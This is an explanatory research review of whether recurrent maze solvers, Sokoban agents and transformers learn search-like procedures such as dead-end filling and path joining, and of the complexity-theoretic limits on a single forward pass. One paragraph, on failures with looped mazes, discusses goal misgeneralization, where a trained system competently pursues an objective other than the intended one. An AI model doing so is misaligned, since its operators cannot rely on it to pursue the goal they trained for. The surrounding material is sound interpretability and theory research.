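Bansal and colleagues tested whether their networks depend on an unbroken chain of earlier results. On 13×13 mazes, they added random noise to the state after the first iteration. Networks with recall still solved every maze, while networks without it solved none. When they replaced a network's entire state with zeros after it had solved a maze, the network rebuilt the solution if it had recall.

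In another test, they gave the network maze A as input but replaced its state with the state reached after 50 iterations on maze B. The network with both remedies solved maze A every time, taking 29 iterations on average, compared with 22 from a normal start. When they moved the end of a maze two steps closer to the start, networks with recall corrected the path within a few iterations.

Networks without recall had no record of the maze except their state, so they were bound to fail when the experimenters erased or swapped it. Only the noise test is a fair comparison of networks with and without recall. But the results for networks with recall support the idea that they learned a step that improves almost any state, instead of a fixed sequence of 30 operations. Recall explains most of this ability to recover, since networks with recall but without the progressive loss recovered almost as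 reliably.

Later work found that training often fails to produce such a step. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, trained recall networks with fewer channels and found them unstable. The state often grew at each iteration, which could eventually cause numerical overflow. In one test, they trained 30 networks on 32-bit strings to compute, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. Only two exceeded 90% accuracy on 512-bit strings.

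Their solution was to limit the weights so that each iteration brings any two states closer together:

$$\lVert r(\phi, x) - r(\phi', x) \rVert \le K \lVert \phi - \phi' \rVert, \quad K < 1.$$

Repeating a function with this property leads to the same final state from every starting point. This guarantees the recovery that Bansal and colleagues had observed, although the final state could still be a wrong answer. With this limit and a few other changes, 28 of 30 networks exceeded 90% on the long strings. Bear and colleagues also trained networks on 17×17 mazes and tested them on 33×33 mazes. Their networks trained on 9×9 mazes often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger ones.

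Bansal and colleagues believed that their networks settle into a fixed state once they have solved a maze. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* by running the best of those networks for more than 3,000 iterations. The network usually ended up alternating between two states, including on all 100 of the 39×39 mazes they tried. Its answers were still correct because the output layers turn both states into the same path. But in these cases, a program that reads off the answer only after the state stops changing would never produce one.

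### Filling dead ends

None of these results shows what the repeated step does. A researcher at FAR.AI retrained the network and plotted its output after each of 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* reports that the network first marks the dead ends as not on the path, and that these marks then spread back along the corridors. At a junction, they stop until the network has labelled all but one of the corridors that meet there.

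This is a known method called *dead-end filling*. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* gives the rule in its simplest form: at each step, discard every square with only one remaining neighbor, unless it is the start or the end.

In this 5×5 maze, `#` is a wall, `S` is the start and `G` is the end. Each number is the round in which the rule discards that square, and dots mark squares it never discards.

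```
S  .  .  2  1
#  #  .  #  #
5  6  .  .  .
4  #  #  #  .
3  2  1  #  G
```

In round 1, two squares have a single open neighbor: the top right corner and the end of the corridor along the bottom. Removing them turns their neighbors into dead ends, which are removed in round 2. That clears the upper branch, but the square where it began stays because it still has two open neighbors. The lower branch is not fully removed until round 6. After that, every remaining square except the start and end has two open neighbors, so nothing more changes, and the dots form the path.

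To apply the rule, a square needs to know only whether its neighbors are still open. No part of the procedure keeps a list of routes, measures a route or prefers one to another. The path is simply whatever remains. The number of rounds equals the length of the longest dead-end branch, which is why larger mazes tend to need more iterations. (One iteration of the network contains several convolutions and can therefore cover more than one round.)

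If the wall to the left of `G` is missing, the bottom corridor no longer has a dead end, so the rule discards only the two squares at the top right and then stops. Two routes remain, one of 8 steps and one of 12. The rule leaves both marked as part of the answer and cannot choose the shorter.

### Where the network departs from the rule

Knutson and colleagues used this weakness to test the network. They generated 143,000 mazes of various sizes, many with loops, and found that the network's output matched that of dead-end filling in 98.8% of cases. On mazes with loops, the network's output kept the loops, as dead-end filling would, and running it beyond 30 iterations did not help. These shared mistakes matter most, because any correct method gives the same answer on a maze without loops.

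A network can produce the same outputs as an algorithm without following the same steps. Knutson and colleagues say that a network "emulates" an algorithm when their outputs agree, and note that the agreement would be stronger if their intermediate states matched too. FAR.AI's plots are evidence of this stronger agreement, but they cover only one maze.

Unlike dead-end filling, the network often fails when the start is moved. In every training maze, the start was a dead end. Knutson and colleagues instead put it at random positions, often in the middle of a corridor or at a junction. Dead-end filling still solves these mazes. If `S` stood two squares further right in the example, the rule would discard the two squares behind it like any other dead end. But the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. It did worse the more open neighbors the start had, and its errors were often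 at the start or right next to it. Perhaps it had learned that exactly one corridor leaves the start, which was true of every training maze.

Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes after removing each wall between cells with a small probability. At a probability of 1%, about one maze in seven has a loop, because a 9×9 maze has 16 such walls and $1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$. This small change greatly improved accuracy on a test set that included many mazes with loops. But networks trained on more loops became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and the researchers could not match these networks' behavior to any known algorithm. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they were still uncertain whether any of the networks had truly learned one.

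They suggest that the failures on loops are a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to instill. As in the example of the red doors, the training data fit both goals equally well, because "find the shortest path" and "remove the dead ends" give the same answer on every maze without loops. But the network need not represent a goal to fail this way, since any procedure that works only on mazes without loops would do the same.

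Other recurrent designs may solve mazes differently. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes a network that uses attention to select parts of the image and outputs a list of moves for 39×39 mazes. Its attention moves along the route from the start of the maze, and the paper reports that the network generalizes to larger mazes. This looks more like tracing a path than filling dead ends, though attention maps show only where the network gets its information. Training on mazes can still be unstable. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) omits a comparison network called RMT from its maze results because of this instability and because RMT did not complete its training schedule.

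### Solving mazes without comparing routes

Dead-end filling is an iterated algorithm, but it isn't search, because it never compares candidate plans. It rejects a branch because the branch leads nowhere, without predicting how good a route would be, and when two routes reach the end it returns both. Treating every open corridor as a candidate and every discarded branch as a rejected partial plan stretches the definition of search too far. The Sokoban agent goes further than dead-end filling because the winner-takes-all mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues found leaves only one route active.

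Each training maze had only one route, so the networks never had to choose between routes. Training is therefore unlikely to have produced a mechanism for comparing them, which makes these networks poor evidence about whether recurrence leads to search.

Bansal and colleagues tried the same type of network on chess puzzles, where comparing options should matter more. They trained networks to find the best move in the 600,000 easiest puzzles of a collection and tested them on the next 100,000. The recurrent network with both remedies solved 82.7%, compared with 61.2% for a feed-forward network. It also led by 94% to 83% on new puzzles of the same difficulty as the training set, whereas in mazes it had no lead at the training difficulty. Tests on much harder puzzles hit a ceiling that the researchers did not explain. They did not work out how the network chooses its moves, so its advantage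 could come from search or from better pattern recognition.

Bear and colleagues tried the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Here many routes are valid and the whole difficulty lies in finding a good one. With 15 cities and random distances, their network's trips had an average length of 3.99. Random trips averaged 7.5, but the simple rule of always going to the nearest unvisited city averaged 2.85. The network had learned something useful, but it did worse than a method that never looks more than one step ahead. (Bear and colleagues think that its reliance on small patches of the distance table may be partly to blame.)

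The maze networks are most useful to the transfer argument as evidence about repetition, because they show that training on examples of problems and solutions can produce a step that stays useful for hundreds of times more iterations than were used in training. A fixed-depth network cannot run extra iterations. But on mazes of the size used in training, feed-forward networks of equal depth did just as well. Dead-end filling is also easy to spread over distinct layers, with each layer discarding the squares that the previous one turned into dead ends. None of these studies checked whether the feed-forward networks solve small mazes this way, but their failure on 13×13 mazes suggests that they had at least not learned the step in every layer.

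## Do networks without recurrence plan in the same puzzles?

The transfer argument assumes that search depends on repeating a step. Researchers can test part of this by studying a network without recurrence on the same puzzle. If an agent that applies each layer once and has no memory also plans its moves in Sokoban, then planning, at least, does not need recurrence.

The usual network for this comparison is a residual network, or *ResNet*, a stack of distinct convolutional blocks. Each block adds its output to its input, much as a transformer's layers add to the residual stream. A ResNet agent runs each block once per move and then discards its activations, so it must choose every move from the board alone. In principle it can still play perfectly, since the board shows all the information it needs.

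### Plans in agents without recurrence

Guez and colleagues trained a large ResNet alongside their DRC agents. After a billion game steps, it solved 96% of ordinary levels, compared with 99% for DRC(3,3), and it beat all the networks with built-in planning structures. But it learned slowly, solving only 14% of levels after 20 million steps, when the DRC already solved 80%.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet for two billion steps. It has 27 convolutions in sequence, arranged in nine blocks of three, and more than twice as many parameters as their DRC(3,3).

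| Levels solved | Ordinary, after 100 million steps | Ordinary, after 2 billion | Medium, after 100 million | Medium, after 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 87.8% | 97.9% | 18.6% | 59.4% |
| DRC(3,3) | 95.4% | 99.3% | 47.9% | 76.6% |

Much of the DRC's apparent advantage over the ResNet on medium-difficulty levels comes from the ResNet's slower learning. After a billion steps, the ResNet solved 95.4% of ordinary levels, the same share as the DRC after 100 million steps. At those points, the ResNet solved slightly more medium levels than the DRC, 50.0% to 47.9%. The DRC pulled ahead only later in training. Once each agent solved 97.9% of ordinary levels, the DRC solved 66.6% of medium levels and the ResNet 59.4%.

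A probe can also read a plan from the ResNet's activations. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict box directions from the activations of all nine blocks together. Its F1 score was 84.5% on medium levels, close to the DRC probe's score on hard levels, and it was about 80% accurate for moves 50 steps ahead. Probes on single blocks improved over the first four blocks but reached only 63.9%, so different blocks probably hold different parts of the plan.

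The other main findings about the DRC do not carry over to the ResNet. The ResNet's plan does not improve as the game goes on, because the network computes it from scratch at every move. Neither thinking steps nor pacing can help, because the same board always produces the same activations. The paper's introduction calls the ResNet's plan representation causal, but the appendix reports only probes, with no edits to the activations.

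Bush and colleagues did make such edits, in a ResNet with 24 blocks of two convolutions each. Probes for box directions improved up to about the tenth block and probes for the agent's route up to about the sixteenth, after which both got worse. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first computes where the boxes should go and then how the agent has to walk.

They then repeated their experiment on hand-made levels with a short route and a long one, using probe vectors at four times the normal strength. Edits at the first block were very successful at redirecting both the agent and the boxes. In later blocks, edits to the agent's route worked better than edits to a box's route.

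The success of the edits at the first block is hard to interpret. After two convolutions, the activations at a square can depend only on nearby squares, so the network cannot have much of a plan yet. Bush and colleagues propose that it makes a rough plan there and refines it later. But adding the vector for "never" along the short route might also change how the network represents the board, as if a wall had been drawn across the route. This objection applies less to edits in later blocks.

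Bush and colleagues also drew the network's plan after each block in four levels. In two of them, the network had a working plan by the tenth block. In one, it first assigned two boxes to the same target and then reassigned one of them, as the DRC sometimes does, and its routes seemed to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. These pictures suggest search as strongly as similar pictures of the DRC do, but researchers later found the DRC's mechanism in its weights. Nobody has looked for extension kernels or competing routes in a ResNet. The evidence supports the view that distinct layers improve a plan one after another, but whether the network searches is still an open question.

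### What a carried state adds

ResNets differ from DRCs in more than recurrence. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer comparison, between pairs of similar agents trained on Sokoban. In each pair, one agent carried its hidden state from move to move and the other did not. Neither looped its layers within a move.

They also held the amount of computation per move roughly constant. Each layer contains several modules that run side by side, and the work per move is approximately

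$$W \approx L \cdot E \cdot C(d),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $E$ is the number of modules in each layer and $C(d)$ is the cost of one module of width $d$. A deeper agent therefore has to have fewer or narrower modules. After 50 million steps of training, the best agents at each depth solved these shares of 1,000 ordinary test levels:

| Layers per move | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
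| Small budget, state carried | 86.0% | 91.9% | 92.7% | 86.1% | 79.0% |
| Small budget, no state | 3.2% | 30.5% | 59.6% | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| Large budget, state carried | 96.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| Large budget, no state | 4.6% | 52.9% | 78.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% |

One-layer agents solved most levels when they carried a state from move to move, and almost none when they didn't. The state lets an agent add one layer of computation to its plan at every move instead of having to finish planning within a single move. Agents without a state made up most of the difference with more layers, and at the large budget they were still improving at 16 layers.

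The comparison probably exaggerates the value of the state for two reasons. First, 50 million steps is early in training for a network without recurrence, as the slow progress of the ResNets shows. Second, the layers contain gates for managing memory, which may favor the agents with a state. Anokhin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with simpler layers, so that the two kinds of agent differed by a single connection. The agents with a state again needed fewer layers.

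The peak at two to four layers also doesn't show that a recurrent agent can't benefit from more. At 16 layers and the large budget, the agent without a state did better than the agent with one. Anokhin and colleagues acknowledge that deep recurrent networks may be harder to train, because training has to trace errors back through many layers and many moves.

Probes gave some insight into how a shallow agent manages. A recurrent agent with four layers started a level with a more complete plan than one with two layers, but the second caught up within a few moves, and the two solved nearly the same share of levels. An agent with one layer narrowed the gap to one with eight but never quite closed it. (The researchers probed only recurrent agents, so these results are no evidence about plans in the others.)

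A parallel experiment on text used small transformers trained on about a billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The recurrent version feeds the last layer's output at one token into the first layer at the next, which an ordinary transformer cannot do. At the small budget, a recurrent transformer with two layers predicted unseen text about as well as the best ordinary one, which had 16 layers. In other settings, recurrent models did best with two or four layers, while ordinary ones kept improving up to 16 or 32.

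On text, the carried state let the model use fewer layers but didn't make its predictions much better. That is mildly encouraging for transfer, because it suggests that distinct layers can do most of what a carried state does for predicting text at this scale. But an average over web text could hide a few tokens that need a long computation. The recurrent model also has to process training text one token after another, and in preliminary measurements its two-layer version trained at about a fifth of the speed of the 16-layer transformer.

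### Looping without memory

*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite case, an agent that repeats its layers but carries nothing from one move to the next. The agent runs its core block of two transformer layers up to 16 times per move, stopping when another pass would barely change its move probabilities.

The comparison agent was a stack of 16 such blocks with separate weights, which gave it the same maximum depth of 32 layers but 16 times as many parameters. After 100 million steps, the looped agent solved about twice as many ordinary Sokoban levels as the stack. It also did much better on Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. On 20 robot-arm tasks that need less planning for each action, the two were nearly equal, with average success rates of 69.7% and 68.5%. A single block that ran only once failed to learn Sokoban at all.

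The two large networks have the same depth and neither has a memory, so the difference in Sokoban comes from the effect of weight sharing on training. The difference may be temporary, because Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet was far from its final performance after 100 million steps.

Sharing weights within a move seems to matter much less when an agent carries a state from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues trained two more DRC agents for 100 million steps each. DRC(9,1), with nine distinct layers, solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and DRC(1,9), with one layer repeated nine times, solved 84.9%. Both had readable plans, though in DRC(9,1) the plan for boxes was clear only in layers 6 to 8. Distinct layers probably did so well here because an agent with a state reuses its weights anyway, applying the same nine layers to the same plan at the next move.

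Rusch and colleagues also tested the effect of depth separately from the ability to run longer on harder inputs. They trained versions of their agent that always ran 4, 8 or 16 loops. The versions with 4 and 8 loops did substantially worse with the same number of parameters, so serial depth matters even when parameter count doesn't change. The version with 16 loops did as well as the agent that chose when to stop, though that agent rarely needed all 16. In levels it solved, it averaged about 6 loops when one push remained and more than 10 when 19 remained. In levels it failed, the number of loops had no clear relation to difficulty.

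Stopping early therefore saved time without improving play. The paper also proves that the saving can be arbitrarily large. In a family of decision problems with inputs of about $n$ bits, any perfect policy of bounded program length that runs for the same number of steps on every input needs more than $n^2$ steps, while one that stops early on easy inputs needs only about $n$ on average. This means that being unable to run longer doesn't make a fixed-depth network play worse, as long as it has enough layers for the hardest input it will receive.

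Rusch and colleagues looked for a plan in the looped agent by training probes to predict an optimal solution's upcoming pushes, including which box moves and in which direction. Between the first loop and the sixteenth, accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push and from 30% to 45% for the fourth. For the sixteenth push it barely changed, from 27% to 30%, although a probe on the unprocessed board reached only 16%. So the agent mostly uses the loops to refine its next few pushes, and represents later ones only roughly. This evidence for a plan representation is weaker than the evidence from the DRC, because the probes predict the optimal solution, which the agent does not always follow, and the researchers did not edit the activations.

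### Counting layers

| Sokoban agent | Layers in sequence per move | Reuses weights within a move | Carries a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Anokhin and colleagues, best with state | 4 | No | Yes |
| Anokhin and colleagues, best without state | 16 | No | No |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, ResNet | 27 | No | No |
| Bush and colleagues, ResNet | 48 | No | No |
| Looped Actor | Up to 32 | Yes | No |

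The successful agents without a state use more layers per move than the DRC, as expected if they must fit the whole plan into one pass. Their depths are within the range of large language models. Giving the DRC five thinking steps adds only 45 layers. But because the DRC carries its state from move to move, its computation can accumulate across 270 layers in a typical 30-move solution.

A transformer layer can also move information farther than a convolutional layer, because attention can reach any earlier token in a single layer. The DRC's kernels move information one square per layer, so crossing the eight-by-eight board diagonally takes seven layers, and following a winding path takes more. The DRC's pooled summary of the board is faster, but it loses most of the detail about where things are.

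In a corridor of 16 steps with no side branches, a convolutional network that extends a path by one square per layer from both ends needs eight layers to connect them. A network with attention could do it in four. If each square starts with a pointer to the next square along the corridor, the first layer can replace that pointer with the one stored at the next square, which points two steps ahead. The second layer extends this to four steps, the third to eight and the fourth to 16.

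Other differences also favor the convolutional network, so 45 of its layers are not equivalent to 45 layers of a language model. The convolutional layers have the layout of the board built in, while a language model that reads the board as text has to learn which tokens stand for neighboring squares. In the language model, information also passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the token for a square near the start of the description never receives information about the squares below it.

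### What still separates these agents from language models

Even without recurrence, these networks differ from language models in several ways, and the shape of their activations may be the most important. In the ResNets, as in the DRC, each square of the board has its own position in the activations, and nearby squares interact directly. Bush and colleagues note that this makes the DRC particularly well suited to planning on a grid. They expect that other kinds of agents, such as those that control simulated robots, may not store their plans in such a convenient form. The Looped Actor uses attention, which brings it closer to a language model, but for puzzles it also applies a convolution over the grid in every loop.

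The DRC's plans were harder to find even in another grid game. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the player collects food in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The probe that had worked for the agent's route in Sokoban found little. A probe for only the next 16 steps worked better. The agent seemed to plan only as far as a nearby goal, such as a power pill, and to change large parts of its plan often. Sokoban may encourage planning for the whole game, since nothing in it moves unless the player does.

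All these Sokoban agents also trained on a single task. Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet trained for two billion steps and used all of its three million parameters for one puzzle. A language model has many more parameters, but planning has to share them with everything else that helps to predict text, and skill at any particular puzzle helps to predict few documents.

Finally, the agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards an early move for what it makes possible much later. Text prediction scores each token separately, so planning ahead is useful only where it helps predict the next token or leaves behind results that later tokens can use. This difference is smaller for language models that also go through reinforcement learning. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which learned to correct itself in its written reasoning largely through such training. But that training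 can reward planning in the text as well as within a forward pass, and a model that can write its plan down has less need to finish planning in one pass.

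## What can a transformer compute in one forward pass?

The Sokoban and maze experiments show what particular networks learned. Complexity theorists ask more generally what a fixed-depth transformer could compute in one pass with the best possible weights. Some of their results seem to support the transfer argument. If standard conjectures hold, no such transformer can correctly tell, for graphs of every size, whether a route exists between two points, and finding routes is a basic part of search.

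### Circuits and complexity classes

The theory treats a transformer as a *circuit*, a set of logic gates wired together without loops. Each gate combines earlier values, for example by outputting 1 only if all of them are 1. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so circuit depth corresponds to serial depth.

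A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at every length $n$ takes a family of circuits, one per length, all built by the same simple rule. Theorists sort problems into classes by how fast these circuits must grow with $n$, or by how much time or memory an ordinary computer needs. Growth is *polynomial* if it is no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$.

| Class | Resources | Example |
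|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which give 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | Counting, multiplying, sorting |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to $\log n$, polynomial size; gates with at most two inputs | Evaluating a logical formula |
| L | A computer with working memory proportional to $\log n$ | Connectivity in undirected graphs |
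| NL | The same, but the computer may guess, and the answer is yes if some series of guesses leads to yes | Connectivity in directed graphs |
| P | A computer running for polynomial time | Evaluating any given circuit |

Each class contains all the classes listed above it. "Constant depth" means the circuit for a million inputs is no deeper than the circuit for ten, though it can be far larger.

*Directed graph connectivity* is the most useful example here. A directed graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by one-way connections (edges), and the problem is to decide whether any route leads from a given start to a given target. A puzzle takes this form if its positions are the vertices and its legal moves are the edges. A computer that is allowed to guess needs very little memory, because it only has to remember its current vertex and how many steps it has taken, which takes about 20 bits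 for 1,000 vertices. The problem is also *complete* for NL, meaning that a simple translation turns any problem in NL into a connectivity problem. If TC0 circuits could solve connectivity, they could therefore solve everything in NL.

### Why a forward pass has constant depth

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about such models. The main limit is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, which stores each number with a multiple of $\log n$ bits, can solve only TC0 problems in a single pass.

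The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and then connects the circuits. Multiplying a query by a key takes constant depth. Attention also averages values from up to $n$ tokens, and majority gates can add that many numbers in constant depth. The feedforward network processes all the tokens in parallel. If one layer needs depth $c$, a model with 32 layers needs depth $32c$ regardless of the text's length, although a longer text requires a wider circuit.

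The number of bits matters because a model needs about $\log_2 n$ of them just to tell $n$ positions apart. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a constant number of bits can solve only problems in AC0. No such model can even decide whether more than half of a text's characters are the letter *a* for texts of every length.

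Work from 2026 has refined these limits without changing the main one. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) study transformers that receive extra blank tokens as working space. They show that numerical precision and depth determine what these models can compute. A wider residual stream makes no difference once the model can tell its positions apart. The choice between ordinary attention and the simplified kind that many proofs assume doesn't matter either.

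### Which limits are proved

A forward pass provably stays within TC0, but nobody has proved that directed connectivity lies outside it. The step from AC0 to TC0 is the only one between consecutive classes in the table that is known to add problems. TC0 might even equal P, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out.

Most theorists expect that TC0 is smaller than NC1. If so, a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve directed connectivity, because NL contains NC1. Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results that OpenAI released in October 2026, includes no proof of this conjecture. It does include a proof that random choices don't let a computer with logarithmic memory solve more problems, but directed connectivity involves guessing, which is different from random choice and probably more powerful.

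Conjectures of this kind are less secure than they seemed a year ago. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used assumption that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. The complexity theorist Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%, and that a proof in November of a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, raised it to 96%. Even a proof that P differs from NP would leave open whether TC0 contains connectivity, because NP is a much larger class than NL.

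### Joining paths instead of extending them

Suppose the target is 64 edges from the start. The obvious method works outward from the start, marking every vertex one edge further away at each step. This takes 64 sequential steps, so a transformer that does one step per layer would need 64 layers.

Joining known paths is much faster, as in the earlier example of the corridor, where each square needed only one pointer. In a general graph a vertex can have many outgoing edges, so the method has to keep track of every pair of vertices. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if a path of at most $2^\ell$ edges leads from $i$ to $j$. At the beginning, $B_0(i,j)$ is true if there is an edge from $i$ to $j$ or if they are the same vertex. Each round then applies the rule

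$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j).$$

A path of up to two edges joins two single edges, a path of up to four joins two of those, and so on:

| Rounds of joining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest path covered, in edges | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

After $k$ rounds the method has covered all paths of up to $2^k$ edges, so six rounds do the work of 64 single steps.

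The joining method needs more width than the step-by-step method. A path of 64 edges passes through 65 vertices. The step-by-step method keeps one mark per vertex, or 65 in all, while the joining method keeps one for each of the $65^2 = 4{,}225$ pairs. In each round, the joining method checks every possible midpoint for every pair, which makes $65^3 = 274{,}625$ checks, or about 1.6 million over six rounds. The step-by-step method makes at most about 270,000 checks in total, even if it looks at every possible edge at every step. The joining method therefore does more work, but it can do most of it in parallel.

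Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show how a transformer could run this method. The model reads the graph as $n^2$ tokens, one for each possible edge. It also receives $n^3$ blank *padding tokens*, one for each combination of a pair and a midpoint. It uses 17 layers to prepare, mainly so that each token can work out which pair or combination it represents. Each round then takes two layers. In one layer, the padding token for $(i,k,j)$ looks up whether the model has found paths from $i$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $j$. In the other, the token for $(i,j)$ checks whether any midpoint worked. One more layer reads off the answer, so the total is

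$$18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil \text{ layers.}$$

A graph with 64 vertices would take 30 layers and 262,144 padding tokens. (The construction lets some attention heads look at later tokens, which language models cannot do. Extra padding can make up for this.)

By this formula, 80 layers are enough for a graph with 2.1 billion vertices, a limit that Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded. But for a graph that size, the construction would need about $10^{28}$ padding tokens, so width becomes the limiting factor long before depth does.

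Does joining paths count as search? In the version above it finds out whether a path exists without choosing between paths, much as dead-end filling does. It takes only a small change to make it choose. Let $D_\ell(i,j)$ be the length of the shortest path found so far, and replace the rule with

$$D_{\ell+1}(i,j) = \min_k \left[ D_\ell(i,k) + D_\ell(k,j) \right].$$

Each round now generates one candidate path for each midpoint, computes the length of each path and keeps the shortest. That meets the definition of search. Each round still takes constant depth, because TC0 circuits can add numbers and find the smallest number in a list.

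### What loops and written tokens add

The construction repeats the same two layers in every round, so it also works in a looped transformer. A looped model can handle graphs of any size with one set of weights if the number of loops grows in proportion to $\log n$.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC$^0$. If its number of loops also grows like $(\log n)^d$, it can solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$, where circuit depth may grow at the same rate as the loops. Directed connectivity is in TC$^1$, so a padded transformer can solve it if the number of loops grows like $\log n$.

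Padding cannot replace loops. It lets the model do more in parallel, but it adds no sequential steps because the content of padding tokens is fixed in advance. In theory, a fixed-depth transformer with any polynomial amount of padding stays within TC0.

Each written token adds a step in sequence. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes $T$ tokens before answering can reproduce any circuit with $T$ gates. Intuitively, it writes down the value of one gate at a time. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe another construction that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. Each token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the recorded movements and looks for the last time the machine was there. With a polynomial number of written tokens, transformers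 can solve exactly the problems in P.

| What the model may use on inputs of length $n$ | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| One pass at fixed depth | Only problems in TC0 |
| One pass at fixed depth, with padding | Exactly TC0 |
| One pass with about $\log n$ loops and padding | Exactly TC$^1$, including directed connectivity |
| One pass with about $(\log n)^d$ loops and padding | Exactly TC$^d$ |
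| About $\log n$ written tokens | Only problems in TC0 |
| A polynomial number of written tokens | Exactly P |

About $\log n$ loops are enough for connectivity, while $\log n$ written tokens add nothing beyond TC0, because a loop passes on much more information than a token does. A written token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only polynomially many possible chains of about $\log n$ tokens, and a constant-depth circuit can check them all in parallel. For each chain, it checks whether every token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. If the model always writes its most likely token, only one chain passes, and the circuit gives the answer that follows from that chain. A loop passes on the whole residual stream at every token, and this has far too many possible states for a circuit to try them all.

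This comparison has little to do with how people use language models. For a text of a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is only about 20, but reasoning models often write thousands. The polynomial can also be enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about $n^{17}$ chains of length $\log_2 n$. So even a short chain may let a model do things that no realistic single pass could.

Looped transformers probably can't solve some problems either, unless the number of loops grows much faster. One is evaluating an arbitrary circuit, where each gate may depend on the output of the one before it. Another is planning in Markov decision processes, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to argue that shallow networks can't plan much. A model that writes enough tokens can solve both, because both are in P.

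### Which tasks need a chain of thought?

A written chain of thought helps only on tasks that one pass cannot already do. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measure this limit by a task's *ceiling*, the best accuracy that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can reach as the inputs get longer. Running a transformer a fixed number of times amounts to such a circuit. So if an experimenter replaces a model's chain of thought with filler, the model's accuracy on long inputs cannot stay above the ceiling, however it was trained. The same holds for a model that loops a fixed number of times.

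In the paper's main example, the model reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and has to work out the single rearrangement that results from doing them all in order. Each is one of the 60 rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, in the slightly strengthened form that the proof assumes, the accuracy ceiling for long random lists is one in 60, the same as guessing. Adding up minutes on a clock face also has 60 possible answers, but the ceiling is 100% because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a circuit can add them all at once.

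He and colleagues trained small transformers on the rearrangement task. Models that wrote down each intermediate result solved the task at every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the intermediate results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

Their tests on large models are less informative about the theory. They gave Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters the same task in words. With its full chain of thought, the largest model solved 62% of problems with four rearrangements and 29% of those with eight. Without one, no model scored above 3% at any length. But the theorem sets no limit for lists of four, and the models also failed without a chain on the clock-like version, which has a ceiling of 100%. Something other than serial depth must have caused at least some of these failures,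 perhaps the difficulty of looking up the right entries in a long prompt.

The researchers also removed the chain of thought from four models solving competition mathematics. On the MATH-500 problem set, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. This shows how much these models depend on what they write, but not how much written reasoning the problems require. Nobody knows the highest accuracy the models could reach without it, and a model trained to reason in text may not be at its best when forced to answer at once.

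### Do these limits rule out search in a forward pass?

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but real puzzles and models are finite. He et al. note that at any single input length, a large enough circuit can be a lookup table with the right answer for every input. Showing that a particular model cannot search on a particular puzzle would require taking into account the model's number of layers and width, which the complexity classes don't specify.

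In the Sokoban levels used in the experiments, four boxes and a player on an eight-by-eight board can be in at most about 38 million positions. If each position is a vertex, 26 rounds of joining paths would be enough to decide whether a level can be solved. At two layers per round, this would take 52 layers, a depth within the range of large language models. But the table of pairs would have more than $10^{15}$ entries, so no real model could do it this way. The trained agents need much less because they plan routes for boxes over the board's 64 squares. Six rounds are enough for one route on a board of this size.

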